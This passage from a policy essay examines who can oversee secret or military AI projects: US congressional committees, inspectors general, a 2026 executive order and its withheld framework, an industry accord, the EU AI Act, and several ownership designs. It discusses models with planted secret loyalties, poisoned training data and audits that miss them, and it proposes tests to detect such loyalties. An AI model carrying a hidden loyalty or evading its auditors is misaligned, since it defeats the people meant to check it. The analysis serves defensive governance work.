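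People who feel distrusted may behave worse. *Stripped of Agency* (Chase Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reported that employees who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. This seems to conflict with the restaurant study, possibly because monitoring deters people when it targets a specific offence but causes resentment when it covers everything they do. If so, a log of every change to the training data should do less harm than software that watches every employee's screen.

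Secrecy between teams could strengthen the leaders these safeguards should restrain. Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting the filtering of training data among separate teams, so that no single insider learns how to get poisoned text past all the filters. They concede that this concentrates power in the few researchers who know the whole system. Such secrecy would also make the executive's story about a confidential customer more believable. Where staff often work on projects they can't discuss, an engineer has no reason to doubt it, and asking colleagues may itself break the rules.

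A company can reduce this danger by letting more employees see how a model has changed than can copy it. Few people need to handle the weights, but hundreds could safely know that someone added 300 training conversations, who approved them and what they were for. Anthropic's policy applies a similar idea to its risk reports, requiring that at least 200 employees receive them without redactions. A spy among those employees would learn something about the company's weaknesses, but an executive trying to hide something would have to deceive many more people.

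## Public oversight of secret AI projects

A company's safeguards can fail when its leader wants them to, so someone outside the company may have to check on it. Journalists, most researchers and the public can't do this for a classified project. In the United States, the job falls mainly to a few congressional committees and the inspectors general of government agencies. They can see classified information, but they depend heavily on the executive branch to tell them it exists.

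### Who may look inside a classified programme

The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee, created in the 1970s after investigators found that the CIA and FBI had spied on Americans. The law requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. The armed services and appropriations committees oversee military programmes. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do.

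The Pentagon keeps some of its secrets in special access programmes, which limit knowledge to a list of named people, even among those with Top Secret clearance. It must report on these programmes to the defence committees in Congress every year and give them 30 days' notice before it starts a new one. But the defence secretary can waive the normal report on national security grounds and tell only the chair and senior opposition member of each committee or subcommittee. The Pentagon could lawfully run an AI project this way and tell only about a dozen of the 535 members of Congress.

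The few legislators who are briefed on a secret project may not be able to judge what they hear. In July 2003, after a briefing on a National Security Agency surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without help. He wrote the letter by hand because he was not allowed to involve his staff. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, from the New York Times. A senator briefed on a secretly trained AI model under the same rules would probably find it even harder to evaluate.

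Congress can check the executive branch by refusing to fund a programme or by subpoenaing documents and witnesses. But a subpoena can take years to produce testimony when an administration resists. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. Each chamber can also vote to publish classified information over the president's objection, although neither appears ever to have done so.

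Inspectors general can demand files and interview staff, so they may find things nobody chose to report. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations or intelligence matters, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Donald Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's, in one night in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate them.

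Courts can act only when someone knows enough to sue, as Anthropic did, so people harmed by a programme they have never heard of can't sue. Even if they find out about it, the government can ask the court to exclude evidence as a state secret, which often ends the case.

### What a legislator could learn about a classified model

Suppose a congresswoman hears a rumour that an AI model on a military network obeys one senior official without the usual checks. If she isn't on any of the relevant committees, she can read the public contract records and write to the Pentagon, which may decline to answer.

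A member of the House Armed Services Committee could ask for a classified briefing on a secret AI model and learn what it is for, what it costs and which tests it passed. But if the project is a special access programme with a waiver, only the committee's chair and ranking member would know about it, and they could not confirm to other members that it exists.

AI developers are another possible source of information for Congress. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House committee staff a classified briefing about models that are good at hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Briefings like these give Congress information that the administration has not filtered, but the companies still choose what to share. They may also not know the answers to Congress's questions. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon does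 with Claude after delivery, and a developer might not know about later training of its model on a military network.

She needs someone she trusts to test the model. The rumour she heard names an official, so testers could give the model several hundred pairs of requests that differ only in who is asking. The technical work might take a day. But no law gives a congressional committee the right to send testers into a classified network, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as in the executive branch, so that legislators do not have to rely on the people they are checking.

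Testers would also need their own equipment. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed computer files belonging to Senate staff who were investigating the CIA. The staff were using a network the CIA provided.

### The June order on access before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires officials to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The scheme is voluntary,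 and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend its two most advanced models worldwide within 90 minutes. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the government's records, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that the department relied on an export-control power that nobody had ever used to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on June 30. After this, companies may not feel free to turn down a voluntary review, which is why Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

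The review would be of limited use against a hidden agenda. It is meant to measure hacking ability, and a model with a secret loyalty could get an unremarkable score. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. A company's most capable internal systems could therefore go unreviewed for months while only a small group inside the company has access to them.

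The arrangement also gives some government officials up to a month's use of models stronger than anything the public has, and influence over which companies get them next. The order calls for protections against "insider-risk" on the government's side. Axios's sources say the rules limit how many government employees can use a model, keep it in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of access. These are sensible precautions against a spy or a thief. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

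### A framework that the government will not publish

The administration finished the rules for these reviews by its August deadline and kept them secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who accepted that the framework might be unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Democratic senators wrote to senior officials that same day with concerns about how the framework would work. The companies under review therefore knew more about the rules than some of the legislators who oversee them.

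On August 4 officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Uninvited companies could hardly volunteer for a review whose terms they didn't know. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes the arrangement as secret safety measures and reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

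A Semafor columnist was less alarmed. He thought the government was hiding very little because it had barely begun to work out how to test such models. That may well have been true in August, but people outside the meetings could not tell whether the framework was empty or important.

Protect Democracy asked for the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on September 1. It did not ask for the classified test or its thresholds. It wanted the text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme. The government agreed in September to look for these records, and on October 30 it withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it found:

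- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government offered as the record of its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, that tell AI companies which partners may have a model early.

The emails and letters begin on June 25, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the rules. The government argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Its case is reasonable, since a list of power companies with early access to a powerful hacking model would interest a foreign spy.

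Its case for withholding the framework is weaker. One of the exemptions it claims applies only to properly classified information, but in August an official referred to the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal, and a ruling could come too late to be useful, because developers release new models every few weeks or months. Other requesters face long waits too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year.

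The public has also lost its main source of government test results. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* reports that in June officials told CAISI, the federal centre that had tested DeepSeek's models, to stop publishing its reviews while the government put the new order into effect. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and "Super Intelligence" had replaced "AI" in its name. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House might therefore be among the first to learn if the centre found that a model favoured the president.

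### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed a short agreement with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company training frontier models is supposed to set up. Staff monitor models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

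Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they must set minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. But auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies agreed these dates with a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One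 of his deputies is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. The task force has 120 days from mid-October to do its work and has also commissioned a report on "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

An outside auditor and a board committee could both help against a rogue engineer, and perhaps against an executive. Their effectiveness depends largely on what the auditor can see and whether the board can stand up to the chief executive. Auditors who can only question a model tend to miss loyalties planted in it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

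None of the four layers reports to Congress or the public. If the government asked a company to secretly change a model, the auditor might discover the change, but under the accord the auditor would have nobody outside the company to tell.

### What European regulators can inspect

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had powers under the EU's AI Act that no American regulator has. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, request access to the source code, and test the model directly or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

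The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company builds them. If a developer sells one model to banks and a modified version to an army, regulators can inspect only the version sold to banks under the Act. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have trouble overseeing a system that a company uses only internally.

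European inspections could still reveal something about military models. If someone plants a loyalty early in training, it may be present in every version of the model, including the one the Commission can test. But the Commission won't find it there if someone adds it later to the military version alone.

The military exemption is defensible, because the EU's treaties make each member state responsible for its own national security, and few governments would let officials in Brussels examine their weapons. National parliaments are supposed to examine them instead, but they face many of the same difficulties as Congress.

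### One national project

Some people think that no amount of oversight will make private companies suitable owners of very advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would and should take charge. He expected a national project by 2027 or 2028, in which the leading companies would work for the government much as weapons manufacturers do, and the core researchers would work in a secure facility.

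His main concern is China. He argues that a start-up cannot keep its research secrets and model weights from a determined intelligence service, and that a stolen model would wipe out America's lead overnight. He thinks protecting that lead would also make AI safer, because a country that is well ahead has time to spend months solving a safety problem. He also argues, much as the government did against Anthropic, that an unelected chief executive should not command AI that will decide wars.

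The democratic argument is good, but it depends on ordinary checks reaching a project this secret. In practice, those checks might amount to a dozen legislators without technical staff and an inspector general whom the president can dismiss. A single project would also have no rival developer whose models could be used to check its own. Secrecy might not stop spies either, since Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos.

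### Several developers with shared access

Forethought recommends against a single project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. It prefers several developers that share the use of their strongest systems with independent bodies. The legislature, outside auditors and other companies could run the models without receiving the weights, so no small group would have exclusive access. The armed forces would buy from several suppliers, and no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

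Forethought admits that a determined leader could dismantle many of these protections, but argues that removing some of them would require other people's consent. Others might prevent a plot from starting, because many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Leaders who don't know who will be ahead in a few years also have a selfish reason to support limits that bind everyone.

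However, competition creates risks. Each additional developer is another target for theft and another company that may cut corners to stay ahead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Sharing access also gives more people a chance to misuse a model, for instance to design a weapon.

Under the June order, as in this design, several companies stay independent and outsiders get early access. But the government helps choose those outsiders and keeps their names secret, so the public can't check whether they are independent of it.

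### Disclosure of internal use

A less drastic proposal would leave ownership unchanged and require companies to disclose how they use their models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rules triggered by public release come too late, because a company could use unreleased models to speed up its own research and gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. Other dangerous industries are regulated before they release a product. An American laboratory, for example, must register before it keeps certain deadly germs, even if it never sells anything.

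Under Apollo's proposal, each company would write down who may use its internal models and for what, and set up an oversight board to enforce these rules. The company would also give selected government agencies confidential information about its most capable systems and agree on emergency plans with them. Delaney and colleagues later proposed a reporting format that would put much of this into practice.

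Disclosure costs little compared with nationalising an industry, and it would be useful under any of the other designs. But it relies on whoever receives the reports, which is a serious weakness. A regulator that answers to the president is a reasonable check on a company's chief executive but a poor one on the president. Sending copies of the reports to a congressional committee would help.

### An international project

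Several governments could build the most advanced AI together and agree not to build it separately. If all the leading countries joined, they would have no one left to race. No single president or chief executive would control the AI, and staff from rival countries would have a strong reason to report each other's tampering.

The United States proposed something like this for nuclear energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, is a more modest precedent. The United States initially owned about 61% of it, and other countries joined to use satellites they could not have built alone.

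An AI project on Intelsat's model would be easier to start than one among equals, but it would protect the other members less from American abuse. China would probably stay out, so the race would continue. If China did join, its engineers would work inside the project, defeating its purpose of keeping secrets from China. Members would also need to detect hidden projects in their own countries, which would require inspections that do not yet exist.

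### How the designs compare

| Design | Theft by foreign states | Abuse by the project's leaders | Abuse by the state | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Strongest security, but one breach could expose everything | Few people outside could notice | The greatest danger, since the state controls the only project | Ends at home but may speed up abroad |
| Several developers with shared access | More places to steal from | Rivals can check one another | The state must win over several companies | Strong pressure to hurry |
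| Disclosure of internal use | Little effect, though the reports are worth stealing | Regulators learn who can do what | Little protection unless Congress also gets the reports | Little effect |
| International project | Many governments' staff inside | Staff from rival states watch each other | No single state is in control, unless one dominates | Could end it if every leading country joins |

A single national project looks like the best option for preventing foreign theft but nearly the worst for preventing abuse by the country's own government. An arrangement with several developers and shared access has roughly the opposite strengths. Disclosure rules do less than the other options but would be the easiest to reverse if they proved to be a mistake.

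### Whether fewer or more people should know

Aschenbrenner and Forethought both accept that spies and would-be dictators are dangerous. They disagree about which danger is greater, and so about how many people should know what a project is doing. Each additional person might be a spy, but might also notice and report an improper order.

A rough calculation suggests that the two risks grow at different speeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 2,000 is a spy, that one in 50 would notice a serious abuse and report it, and that people act independently.

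| People who know | Chance of at least one spy | Chance that someone reports an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |

On these assumptions, going from 10 people to 200 makes abuse much harder to hide and adds a moderate risk of spying, while going further to 2,000 mostly increases the risk of spying. The best number would be lower if the leaders picked only loyal people, because hardly anyone would then report abuse, however many people there were. That is a reason to let someone else, such as Congress, choose some of them.

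The size of a country's lead doesn't settle the argument either, because a bigger lead increases the danger from both foreign theft and the project's own leaders. A rival that steals the best model gains about as much time as it was behind, whether that is three months or three years. But a project three years ahead of everyone would also give its leaders far more power over their own country.

A company can let more of its staff see how a model has changed than copy it. If a government did the same, the disagreement would shrink somewhat. A congressional committee could learn who ordered a change and whose instructions the model now follows without handling the weights. The separation isn't perfect, because a record of how officials use a military model would also be valuable to an enemy. A government at war would have a strong argument for keeping even that record from nearly everyone,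 and its leaders would then be hardest to check.
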